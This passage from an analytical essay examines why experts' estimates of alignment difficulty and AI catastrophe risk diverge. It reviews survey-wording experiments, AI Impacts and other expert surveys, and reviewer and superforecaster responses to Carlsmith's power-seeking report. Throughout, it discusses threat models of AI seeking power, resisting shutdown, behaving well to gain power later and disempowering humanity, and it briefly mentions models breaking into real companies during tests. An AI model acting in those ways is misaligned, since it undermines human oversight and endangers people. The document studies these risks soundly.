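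His chart also has no axis for the deployment setting, so each setting would need its own chart. Even within one setting, the safety tax can vary between tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, specialised agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If 1% of tasks cost ten times as much and the rest cost the same as before, the average cost rises by 9%. But someone has to identify the dangerous tasks in advance, and they could get this wrong. For example, Anthropic's models broke into real companies during tests that were supposed to be simulations.

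The factors may also interact. One reader of McAleese's post argued that people could safely run one human-level AI researcher at human speed without understanding how it works, but not thousands of fast copies, which might together pursue something that no single copy would. McAleese was less worried because many copies can do more work but not much better work, and considered GPT-4 more dangerous than ten copies of GPT-3. If that reader is right, the setting factor should grow with capability. If it were 50 instead of 5 for superhuman systems, Ben's answer would be 2 million researcher-years.

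Researcher-years are not interchangeable either, because some safety work can't start until AI reaches a certain level of capability, and some takes time however many people work on it. Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem would be beyond human scientists if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but a hundred times as many scientists with one year and one try would be in a much worse position.

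Above all, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Even the amount of research already done is uncertain, since the highest estimate in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* is more than seven times the lowest.

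## What have surveys asked, and what did they leave open?

Anna and Ben, who are invented, agreed about everything but gave answers that differed by a factor of 200. Long before anyone polled AI experts, survey researchers studied whether real people do the same, using words as ordinary as "job" and "furniture".

### Experiments with ordinary words

Under the strictest rules for survey interviews, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written and never explains it. If someone asks what a word means, the interviewer says something like "whatever it means to you". These rules are supposed to ensure that everybody answers the same question. In the 1990s the psychologists Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad tested whether they do.

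In their first experiment, published in 1997, professional interviewers telephoned people in a laboratory and asked them questions from large government surveys. The people answered about fictional characters, so the researchers knew the right answers. One question was whether Pat had more than one job last week. In the easy version Pat babysat for one family, and in the hard version for several, which the government's definition counts as a single job. Each person answered six questions about easy cases and six about hard ones. The interviewers never saw the cases, so they couldn't steer anyone towards the right answer. Some interviewers explained nothing, while others could explain the terms in their own words. *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) describes the design in more detail.

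Both methods produced almost perfect accuracy in the easy cases, according to Conrad's summary in *Conversational Interviewing*. In the hard cases, explanations increased accuracy by almost 60%. The 2004 paper also tested interviewers who explained a term only when asked. This helped, but people understood the questions best when interviewers also offered explanations without being asked.

Half the cases in the laboratory were deliberately hard, and hard cases might be rare in real life. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, therefore had interviewers call 227 people across the United States and ask about their own homes and purchases. Everyone answered the same ten questions twice, about a week apart. Interviewers followed the strict rules in the first interview. In the second, they followed the same rules with 118 people but could explain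 the questions to the other 109.

People changed 11.0% of their answers between two strict interviews, probably through ordinary slips of memory. They changed 21.8% when the second interviewer could explain the questions. One person first said that five people lived in the home, then said four after learning that the survey didn't count a sister away at college.

The interviewers also asked people to list the purchases behind each "yes". In the strict interviews, 57% of these purchases fitted the official definitions, compared with 95% in the interviews with explanations. Some people had counted paying their phone bill as buying "telephone or telephone accessories". Others had included petrol and meals in their moving expenses, although the question was about fees paid to professional movers. The government had tested all these questions before using them.

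People hardly ever noticed the problem. The interviewers who could explain the questions had encouraged people to ask about anything they were even slightly unsure of, but in the interviews that Conrad and Schober transcribed, people asked for an explanation of only 6 of the 165 questions. If people can misread "moving expenses" without noticing, AI researchers can probably misread "alignment" without noticing too.

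Floyd Fowler's 1992 study of health surveys suggests that the overcounts and undercounts from misreadings like these often don't cancel out, even in a large sample. Fowler took seven questions from national surveys, found at least one poorly defined term in each, and rewrote them with clearer definitions. The resulting estimates were significantly different, so the vague terms had probably biased the original ones.

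All of this research concerns factual questions, such as how many people live in a house. *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) extended the work to opinion questions and found that explanations help with those too. But interviewers could explain what counted as a job by giving the government's official definition, and they couldn't do the same for "aligned enough", which has no official definition.

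The experiments also suggest a limit to how much undefined terms can explain. People kept 78% of their answers even when interviewers were free to say anything about the questions.

### The one question about difficulty

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has run the largest series of AI surveys, polling machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI includes a direct, or nearly direct, question about how hard alignment is.

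AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) first gives respondents a short argument by Stuart Russell, which it reproduces in full. Russell says that the goals of a "highly advanced AI" may not match the values of the human race, which are very hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay switched on and acquire resources so that it can finish its task. He adds that if its goals leave out something people care about, the system may sacrifice it completely. As with King Midas, he writes, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The survey then asks how hard this problem is compared with other problems in AI, offering five answers from "much easier" to "much harder".

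In 2023, 36% chose "harder" and 21% chose "much harder", as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They had invited everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people took part, or 15% of those contacted. (Most questions went to only some of them.)

So a majority of these researchers thought the problem was harder than most in their field, but it is less clear what they thought the problem was. "Highly advanced" could mean a system slightly better than the chatbots of 2023 or one far beyond any human. Russell doesn't say what job the system does or who is watching it, and the question sets no standard for how reliable a solution has to be. The problem as described also concerns the values of the whole human race, which is a much bigger target than what developers and users intend. A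 reinforcement learning researcher might take the problem to be writing a reward that a robot can't cheat, while someone with more philosophical interests might think of the much older problem of working out what humanity values.

"Hard" needs a point of comparison, and the question gives one, but "other problems in AI" vary widely in difficulty. The same researchers expected AI to fold laundry within ten years but to take 27 years to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Two people who agree about alignment could easily choose different answers if one compares it with laundry and the other with mathematics.

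### Extinction, worded three ways

Grace and colleagues know that wording matters, so they often gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. They used three wordings for one question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

| Cause named in the question | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
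| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Answers to the second version should have been the lowest, or at least no higher than answers to the first. If people die out because they lose control of advanced AI, then AI advances have caused their extinction, and AI advances could also cause it in other ways, such as by helping somebody make a plague. Yet the median for the narrower cause is twice as high. With groups this large, chance would produce such a big gap in the means less than 1% of the time. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, with much smaller groups.

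Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps people who read about loss of control judged a vivid scenario, while those who read about "future AI advances" also thought of benefits such as better medicine.

When "within the next 100 years" was added to the question, the mean was less than two points lower, which could be chance. A complete statement of risk has to include a period, but leaving it out seems to have mattered little here, presumably because most people who expect AI to kill everyone expect it this century anyway.

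Nearly everyone in the survey also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". On average they gave the worst outcome 9%. That is surprisingly low, because the category covers more than extinction and respondents had to assume that very powerful AI exists, whereas in the extinction questions they could allow for the chance that nobody ever builds it. The likelier explanation seems to be that people think differently when they divide 100% among five outcomes than when they give a single probability, though some may think permanent disempowerment wouldn't be extremely bad.

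### Every task or every occupation?

The biggest gap in the survey concerns how capable the AI is. Grace and colleagues asked some people when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others when machines could do this for every occupation. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what anybody would adopt.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. AI Impacts had found a similar gap in 2016, when the median answer was 40 years among people asked about tasks and 90 years among people asked about occupations. The answers were even stranger when the question asked for the probability within twenty years, with a median of 10% for tasks and 0.01% for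 occupations.

Grace and colleagues don't know why answers to the two questions differed. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people also considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them of difficulties. Some may have pictured a machine with hands when they thought about jobs but not when they thought about tasks. Others may have ignored the instruction to judge feasibility and instead estimated how long hospitals would take to replace their surgeons.

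Two of these explanations involve choices that a question on alignment leaves open. Whether the machine has hands is part of its capability, and whether hospitals actually use it is part of its deployment. If either explanation is right, people filled in the missing details differently, and this moved the forecast by 69 years even though the survey had defined its terms quite carefully. But the order of the questions could also have caused the gap. In that case, what people had just been thinking about would have changed their answers without changing what they took the question to mean.

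Some of the other effects clearly don't come from missing details. Grace and colleagues asked half the sample in which year AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and the other half how likely this was by certain years. These are two ways of asking for the same probability curve, but the 50% point was 17 years away in answers to the first question and 34 years away in answers to the second. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

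Sometimes new wording barely changes the answers. Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 people whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority, and for some of them added work on biased AI models to the list of examples. Both groups gave practically the same answers, although one might expect the added example to win support from people who care about discrimination and find talk of extinction silly.

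### Forty-four specialists explain themselves

Most surveys record a number but not what the respondent had in mind. A small survey from May 2021 is more useful in this respect. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term risks from AI at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute. He received 44 replies.

The first question was how likely the future was to turn out drastically worse than it might have because people hadn't done "enough technical AI safety research". The second was the same except for the cause, which was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively, and individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98% on both questions.

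The second question is roughly about the risk from misalignment, but it doesn't specify how capable the AI systems are or what people use them for. Bensinger explained in unusual detail that "enough" research in the first question meant a huge effort, such as ten thousand well-organised top researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone built the AI. Even so, one respondent wrote that they had imagined an effort "much better" than the present one, but not an ideal one. Another couldn't tell whether the question covered cases where researchers solve the problem but developers ignore them. A third was unsure whether a wonderful future counted as drastically worse if it could have been even better.

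Several people also said how they would have answered if they had read a question differently. These comments are the best evidence in any of the surveys that answers depend on how a question is read, because each person's answer changes while their beliefs stay the same.

| What the reading depended on | Answer given | Answer on the other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the safety researchers build the AI themselves or hand a blueprint to others | 15% | About 30% |
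| Whether a disaster is "unintended" if the people deploying the AI didn't care | 96% | 85% |
| Whether to count futures in which nobody builds advanced enough AI | 50% | 15% |
| Whether to count AI that disobeys its users with good results | 56% | 38% |

The first two rows concern how careful the people in charge are, and the third concerns how capable the AI is. At least for these people, unstated details about deployment and capability changed the answer, in one case by more than a factor of three. In the first row, the person expected a greater loss if the researchers build the AI themselves, despite being more optimistic about that case. This is because the question asks how much would be lost through a lack of research, and more is lost if the research would have worked better.

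Only a few people volunteered such comments, and they may have found the questions unusually confusing. Their alternative answers were also fairly close to their original ones, relative to the whole range. The person who moved from 96% to 85% remained one of the most pessimistic in the survey.

Of the 43 people who gave single figures in the response sheet, 29 gave a higher answer to the second question than to the first, 9 gave the same answer to both and 5 gave a lower one. The typical difference was 5 percentage points, but for 12 people it was 20 or more, and one person answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second. That person thought technical research was necessary but nowhere near sufficient, which is a good reason for the two answers to differ.

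The group as a whole also gave higher figures than people in similar surveys. Around the same time, a survey of a broadly similar group asked for the chance of any existential catastrophe due to AI. This should be at least as likely as a catastrophe with a particular cause, but the median answer was 10%. In the discussion under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one reader found this confusing and suspected that people with high estimates had been more likely to reply to Bensinger, or that something about the survey had encouraged high answers. Either is possible, since Bensinger had been arguing publicly that the risk was high and the people who replied may have known it.

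### Do the two camps picture different machines?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the reasons behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed about 1,090 people and got answers from 111, mostly academics in machine learning. They rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and their answers tended to fall into two groups.

The first group sees AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", that people "can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that others generally overstate the risk of catastrophe. The second group sees AI as an uncontrollable agent. They tend to agree that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge "in sufficiently advanced AIs", and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

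The statements refer to different systems. "Our AIs" sounds like the ones people have now or soon will, while "sufficiently advanced AIs" could be as advanced as the reader imagines. Someone could reasonably believe both that people can switch off any chatbot and that a superintelligence would stop them from switching it off. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, but the statements about tools, off switches and self-preservation don't use the term.

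Some of the written comments also suggest that people were thinking of different systems. One person complained that critics assume warnings about catastrophe are all about large language models. Another dismissed the risk, arguing that current language models have no objectives of their own. These two people could disagree about the risk while agreeing about every model that existed in 2025.

However, the difference can't all be a misunderstanding. If one person thinks no future AI will have goals of its own and another expects advanced AIs to fight for survival, they disagree about what is coming. A person may picture a tool because they expect AI to remain a tool. Telling them that the other camp has a different machine in mind wouldn't help much, because they would reply that such a machine will never exist. About 42% of the sample agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about, and people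 who believed this also tended to hold the tool camp's other beliefs.

Field thinks the camps differ partly because many machine learning experts haven't read much about AI safety. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off their AIs, compared with 41% of the rest. Field's explanation is plausible, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to learn the vocabulary of AI safety. Some of the correlations are also weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and gather resources, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

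Field also had people read a short passage and then rate the statements again. Some read Russell on alignment, some Leopold Aschenbrenner on superintelligence, and some an ordinary news article about AI. Their views barely changed. The survey would have been more informative for this purpose if it had described one particular system and asked both camps whether they could turn it off.

### What the field's leaders were asked in 2026

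In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. The median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, with a range of 5% to 95%.

Unlike most, this question states both a harm and a period, but it doesn't mention AI. One person put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Such a war wouldn't be much evidence of how hard it is to align an AI.

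The term "disempowerment" was harder to interpret. One person didn't apply it to a future in which AIs run everything but human preferences still have a major influence. Another put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment quite likely, and added that it might not be bad. A third asked how much control most people have over their time even today. These people may have had the same future in mind and disagreed only about whether to call it disempowerment.

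The organisers defined AGI much more concretely, as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Several people said they forecast a later date because this definition included physical jobs, and one estimated that the date would be one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. The definition was specific enough for people to estimate the effect of changing it, which nobody can do for "highly advanced AI".

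The survey also asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14 on average, which the organisers called perhaps the most surprising result. One summit attendee was not at all surprised and called the question confusing. Some respondents probably assumed that the total could grow and asked for more of everything, while others probably assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another. One respondent wrote that all the problems deserved much more support, so they answered according to which were most neglected.

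So these leaders may have scored misalignment slightly below zero just because they think it already gets a larger share than the risk of people using obedient AI to seize power, which scored +0.78. The score doesn't show that they think misalignment matters less than it used to, or that alignment has become easier. The average also hides some disagreement between people who expected AGI by 2032, who leaned towards more work on misalignment, and the rest, who leaned towards less.

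The survey didn't ask how hard alignment is, but the leaders disagreed about this in memos they wrote for the meeting. Some thought alignment could be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour of recent models. Others thought current models were still misaligned in ways that would be extremely dangerous in more capable ones. They disagreed partly about the models of early 2026 and partly about their successors.

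### Has anyone varied the three choices?

Only a question about difficulty needs a risk threshold, because the answer to a question that asks for a probability is already an estimate of the risk. The table therefore shows how each question described risk, including the harm and the period.

| Question | Capability level | Deployment setting | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: how hard is Russell's problem? | "Highly advanced AI" | Not stated | No standard of success |
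| AI Impacts: extinction | "Future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems" | Not stated | Harm stated; period in one version of three |
| Bensinger: AI not doing what its users wanted | "AI systems" | Not stated | Harm stated loosely; no period |
| Field: turning off AI | "Our AIs" | Not stated | "Behave badly" |
| Summit: extinction or disempowerment | AI not mentioned | Not stated | Harm and period stated |

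None of these surveys asked people how hard alignment would be for two different levels of capability, in two settings or at two risk thresholds. The comparison between tasks and occupations comes closest to testing the effect of capability, but it concerns when AI will arrive, and the two versions differed in several ways. The national security survey asked people for their own risk threshold and found large differences, but it didn't ask how hard that threshold would be to meet.

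The surveys show that wording changes answers, but that doesn't by itself mean experts disagree about alignment because capability, deployment and risk were left unstated. Wording can change answers even when a question leaves nothing out, as with the forecasts of 17 and 34 years. An unexplained gap between answers to two versions of a question could therefore also come from wording alone.

The other reason is that people disagree widely even when they read the same words. In the 2023 survey, the two main versions of the extinction question had means about 3 points apart. Within each version, the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are, was 23 points or more. Which version people saw accounts for less than 1% of the variation in their answers. The rest could come from differences in what they pictured or in what they believed, and we can't tell which from a single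 number per person.

The answers in Bensinger's sheet are some evidence that people disagreed because their beliefs differed. On the question about AI not doing what its users intended, all five people who gave their affiliation as MIRI answered 66% or more, and all six from OpenAI answered 30% or less. If people had filled in the details the question left out at random, the two groups would have overlapped. But colleagues talk to each other, and those at MIRI may have had the same kind of AI in mind as well as the same opinion of it. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI provide a better test because they all judged the same written argument.

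## Does the disagreement survive when the question is fixed?

People who give different answers about alignment may disagree about the world or only about words. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), describes a way to tell which. He starts with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping it between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He passes to its north, east, south and west, but he is never behind it. People who accept both facts can disagree only about what "go round" means.

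Chalmers's method is to ban the disputed word and have the two people look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. That disagreement must be part of the original dispute, so that settling it either way would settle the original too. If they find such a sentence, they disagree at least partly about the world. If they can't, they probably disagree only about the word. For example, two philosophers might argue about whether free will could exist if earlier events determine everything people do. They can ban "free will" and ask whether people would still be morally responsible for their actions. Some pairs will still disagree and others won't, so a dispute over the same sentence can be real for one pair and verbal for another.

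The method works well on the word "hard". Anna and Ben, the invented pair who answered 1,000 and 200,000 researcher-years, can ban the word and instead ask how much work it would take to get the yearly risk from a superhuman programmer with wide autonomy down to 0.01%. They both say 200,000, which ends their dispute. Carla, who had seemed to agree with Ben, says 40 million, so banning the word also reveals a disagreement it had hidden.

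Chalmers allows one exception. If people ban the word for a very basic idea, they may have no other way to state a real disagreement. Two people might agree that a system has a one-in-fifty chance of causing a disaster but disagree about whether anyone ought to run it. If they ban "ought", "acceptable" and every similar word, they can't say what they disagree about, but they still disagree about what to do.

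### A more precise question

The best real test is Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which divides the argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The first two are that people will be able to build a certain kind of AI, called an APS system, and that they will have strong incentives to do so.

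Carlsmith's third premise is that APS systems that are "practically PS-aligned" will be "much harder" to build than those that are "practically PS-misaligned" but "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway".

An APS system has advanced capabilities, makes plans and is strategically aware. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. It uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. It can predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

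A system is practically PS-aligned (PS stands for power-seeking) if, in every situation it actually faces, no problem with its objectives leads it to seek power in ways its designers didn't intend. A refund assistant that sometimes pays the wrong customer could easily qualify.

The premise therefore specifies a type of system, the situations that count and a date. It also replaces "aligned" with the absence of one kind of misbehaviour, which is much narrower than Carlsmith's later definition of solving alignment. Carlsmith's own answer depends on the standard. He expects it to be very difficult to build a *fully* PS-aligned system, which wouldn't seek power in any physically possible situation, but he gives the premise, which is about practical alignment, a probability of only 40%.

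Some of the wording is still loose, especially "much harder", which could mean twice as much work or a hundred times as much. Suppose two reviewers both think there is a 25% chance that the aligned system will take less than twice as much work as the attractive but misaligned one, a 35% chance that it will take two to ten times as much, and a 40% chance that it will take more. If one reads "much harder" as at least twice as much work and the other reads it as more than ten times as much, the first will answer 75% and the second 40%.

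The premise also compares how hard it is to build an aligned system with how hard it is to build a misaligned one that people still want, so it doesn't follow from alignment being hard. If misaligned systems usually misbehave so openly that nobody wants them, the second task may be hard too, and the premise could be false. The premise is true even if alignment is fairly easy, as long as building a system that only looks aligned is far easier.

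Carlsmith acknowledges that his premises aren't precise enough for a prediction market, and that people who disagree about a premise "may not have the same thing in mind". But the premises are still much more precise than the question "How hard is alignment?"

### The reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked for reviews of the report. The table shows the probabilities that Carlsmith and each reviewer gave to the difficulty premise and to an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

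| Reviewer | Difficulty premise | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 0.4% |
| Wallace | 30% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 0.5% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 3.5% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 12% |
| Nanda | 70% | 9% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 65% |
| Lifland | 75% | 30% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 2% |

Nate Soares of MIRI gave a similar premise a 95% probability and put the overall risk above 77%. An anonymous computer scientist gave no figure for difficulty.

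Even with a shared definition, answers ranged from almost zero to 80%. The gap between Carlsmith's 40% and the 75% from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland could in principle come entirely from different readings of "much harder", as in the invented example. The lowest answers are difficult to explain this way, because a person with the beliefs in that example could reach 0.1% only by counting almost nothing as "much harder". The reviewers also give written reasons that have little to do with the phrase.

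### What they disagreed about

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, explained his 15% estimate in the reviewers' questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He mainly objects to Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence, the claim that an APS system that pursues the wrong objectives in some situations will probably also seek power in some situations.

Garfinkel imagines an AI whose trainers penalise it for anything close to violence and for using the only fire exit in its training environment. In a new building, it still refuses to hurt anyone but walks through the fire exits, because it has learned to avoid only the one used in training. The system is misaligned, but it isn't seeking power. He also describes a toy car that has vastly more options once its engine is on. Trainers could easily teach it to leave the engine off, however useful turning it on would be.

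Carlsmith's report uses human evolution as a warning. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people often want other things. Garfinkel finds this only a little concerning. Violence and manipulation often helped our ancestors pass on their genes, whereas AI trainers would almost never reward murder. Trainers would have to reward a long series of increasingly terrible acts to turn a helpful assistant into a conqueror, and he thinks they would notice the clumsy early attempts.

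Carlsmith replied that he worries much more about trainers rewarding good behaviour that has a bad motive than about them rewarding visibly bad behaviour. For example, a system might behave well now so that it can gain power later. Garfinkel agrees that a system that plans could change for the worse without anyone noticing, because it might rehearse its bad ideas internally.

Without the words "hard", "aligned" and "objectives", Garfinkel and Carlsmith could still disagree about how training carries over to new situations. If trainers consistently penalise violence and coercion, the question is whether a system will still avoid them when it becomes far more capable and meets situations that its training didn't cover. Garfinkel finds it fairly easy to imagine that it will. Carlsmith thinks it might, and calls this one of his main sources of optimism, but he isn't sure the system will learn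 this deeply enough. Learning the answer would give both of them reason to revise their estimates, so their dispute is at least partly about facts.

The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest answer, wanted a stronger argument for instrumental convergence and a clearer account of planning and strategic awareness. He still holds the first objection, and in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) he argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the case for catastrophe.

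Another philosopher, David Wallace, had a different reason for his 30%. He suspects that people will need to understand AI goals fairly well before they can build APS systems, and so would solve much of the alignment problem along the way. This is also a factual claim, but it is about how the technology will develop rather than what goals a finished system will have.

Soares's 95% reflects his expectation that alignment will be too hard to finish in the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable AI and somebody deploying one. He doesn't expect it to be harder than every technical problem people have faced. Carlsmith expects people to have years to learn from systems advanced enough to show the real problems. The two could agree that alignment will take ten years of work and still disagree about whether people will have ten years.

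Soares's answer also shows that people may not use a definition, even a careful one. He replaced APS systems with his own idea of dangerous AI and warned that this might explain some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith. He also left out the condition that people have strong incentives to build the systems. His 95% and Carlsmith's 40% are therefore answers to slightly different questions.

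### Difficulty is not the same as risk

The reviewers' estimates of overall risk also depended on much more than how hard alignment is. Carlsmith points out that if nobody could build a plane that reliably stayed in the air, we wouldn't expect constant crashes, because people would stop flying. Similarly, even if alignment is very hard, there might be little harm if people refuse to use AI systems they can't trust.

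The anonymous engineer thought the difficulty premise 80% likely but gave a catastrophe only a 2% chance. Kokotajlo's figures were 75% and 65%. They disagreed most about whether misaligned systems would go on to cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The engineer gave this a 10% chance, because the engineer expected people to learn from smaller accidents, while Kokotajlo gave it 90%. Anyone who compared only their difficulty estimates would have concluded that the engineer was slightly more worried.

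Across the eleven rows in the table, the rank correlation between difficulty and overall risk is about 0.73, where 1 would mean that both columns put people in the same order. Without the engineer it rises to about 0.95, so it depends heavily on one person. Some of the correlation is built in, because most reviewers got their overall estimate by multiplying their answers to the premises, including the one about difficulty.

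Disagreement about difficulty also explains only part of the range in estimates of overall risk. With Carlsmith's other five probabilities held fixed, raising the difficulty estimate from 15% to 80% raises the overall risk from about 2% to 10%. The actual estimates of overall risk in the table, excluding Thorstad's, range from 0.4% to 65%.

A second group of reviewers shows the difference between difficulty and risk even more clearly. The company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to assess the same premises. They first worked alone, then discussed their answers online with each other and with other superforecasters. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) compares their final medians with his original estimates.

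| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned ones do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
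| **All six premises** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters thought alignment was more likely to be hard, yet they gave a catastrophe only a fifth of Carlsmith's probability. Multiplying the first three rows gives 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. Multiplying the next three gives about 0.5% and 25%. The superforecasters were therefore more pessimistic than Carlsmith about whether people would face the problem, but far more optimistic about what would happen next. (Their six medians multiply to 0.2% rather than 1%, because the 1% is the median of their answers about the whole argument.)

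Individual superforecasters varied even more. Before the discussion, two of them were 100% sure of the difficulty premise, but one put the overall risk at 12% and the other at 0.000002%, a six-million-fold difference. The first was certain that misaligned systems would do a trillion dollars of damage, while the second gave this a chance of one in 100,000. Among the 18 who gave clear figures for both difficulty and overall risk, the rank correlation between the two was only about 0.27, which could easily be chance in such a small group.

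### Words, facts and values

Some of the disagreement among superforecasters was about definitions. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two different things. Carlsmith averaged the two sets because counting both was distorting the group's median. As a result, his published table doesn't show how much the definition mattered.

The term used for the AI may also have affected the forecasts. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that people could build APS systems by 2070, but only a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. AGI may be a more demanding standard, though Carlsmith wasn't sure that this justified such a large gap.

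People may also have misunderstood how the premises fit together. One superforecaster's six answers multiply to 0.4%, but this person put the overall risk at 15%. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, but he gave 65%. These differences aren't necessarily mistakes, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Kokotajlo and Soares also worried that dividing an argument into many steps leads people to underestimate how likely its conclusion is.

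Value judgments matter most in the last premise, that permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely a question of ethics. He gave it a 95% probability, while Leopold Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, partly because he thought the AI's values might turn out to be better than human ones. Christian Tarsney gave it 80% and thought that in such a case people perhaps ought to have handed over power anyway.

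Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner gave identical answers on incentives, alignment difficulty and the chance of a trillion dollars of damage, but Aschenbrenner's overall estimate was only about a tenth of Carlsmith's. Aschenbrenner thought APS systems were less likely by 2070 (25% rather than 65%), which lowers the result by a factor of 2.6, and that disempowerment was half as likely (20% rather than 40%). The last premise accounts for the remaining factor of 1.9. So most of their disagreement about risk was factual, a substantial part was probably ethical, and none came from their answers on the difficulty of alignment.

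Answers to the difficulty premise depend much less on values, because the premise isn't about whether power-seeking would be bad. Differences in wording probably explain some of the spread, especially between 40% and 75%. But Garfinkel, Thorstad and Wallace all gave factual reasons for their low answers, which suggests that disagreement about facts explains more. Nobody has measured how much each explains. That would require asking the same reviewers how many times harder they thought alignment would be.

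Neither group represents AI researchers in general. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, chose the first reviewers and paid for the superforecasters' work. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* mentions an economist who didn't want their review published in the same format. Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about these issues are much more worried about AI than average. The reviewers could also see his probabilities, which may have pulled their estimates towards his, so independent answers might have been even further apart.

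The reviewers' figures are also old. They date from 2021 to 2023, before most of the models that Leike and Hubinger now find encouraging existed. Carlsmith had already raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10% by May 2022.

Carlsmith has changed his mind much less in response to the superforecasters. He found the written arguments he had read so far mostly unpersuasive and wasn't sure how far to trust forecasters on questions about the distant future, although their lower estimates made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. In a separate project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts in various fields debated threats to humanity. There too, some of the experts still disagreed significantly with the superforecasters about the chance of extinction after hearing their arguments.

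## When do answers change although the problem looks the same?

Carlsmith raised his estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI from 5% to more than 10%. Both estimates were about the same argument, so readers could tell what he had changed his mind about. It is harder to interpret someone who answers "How hard is alignment?" differently after a few years. They may have learned something about alignment, but they may also have assumed a different capability level, deployment setting or risk threshold, since the question doesn't specify these. A *spurious change* is a change in someone's answer that comes from different assumptions like these, and not from a new view of any fixed problem.

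### What can shift between two surveys

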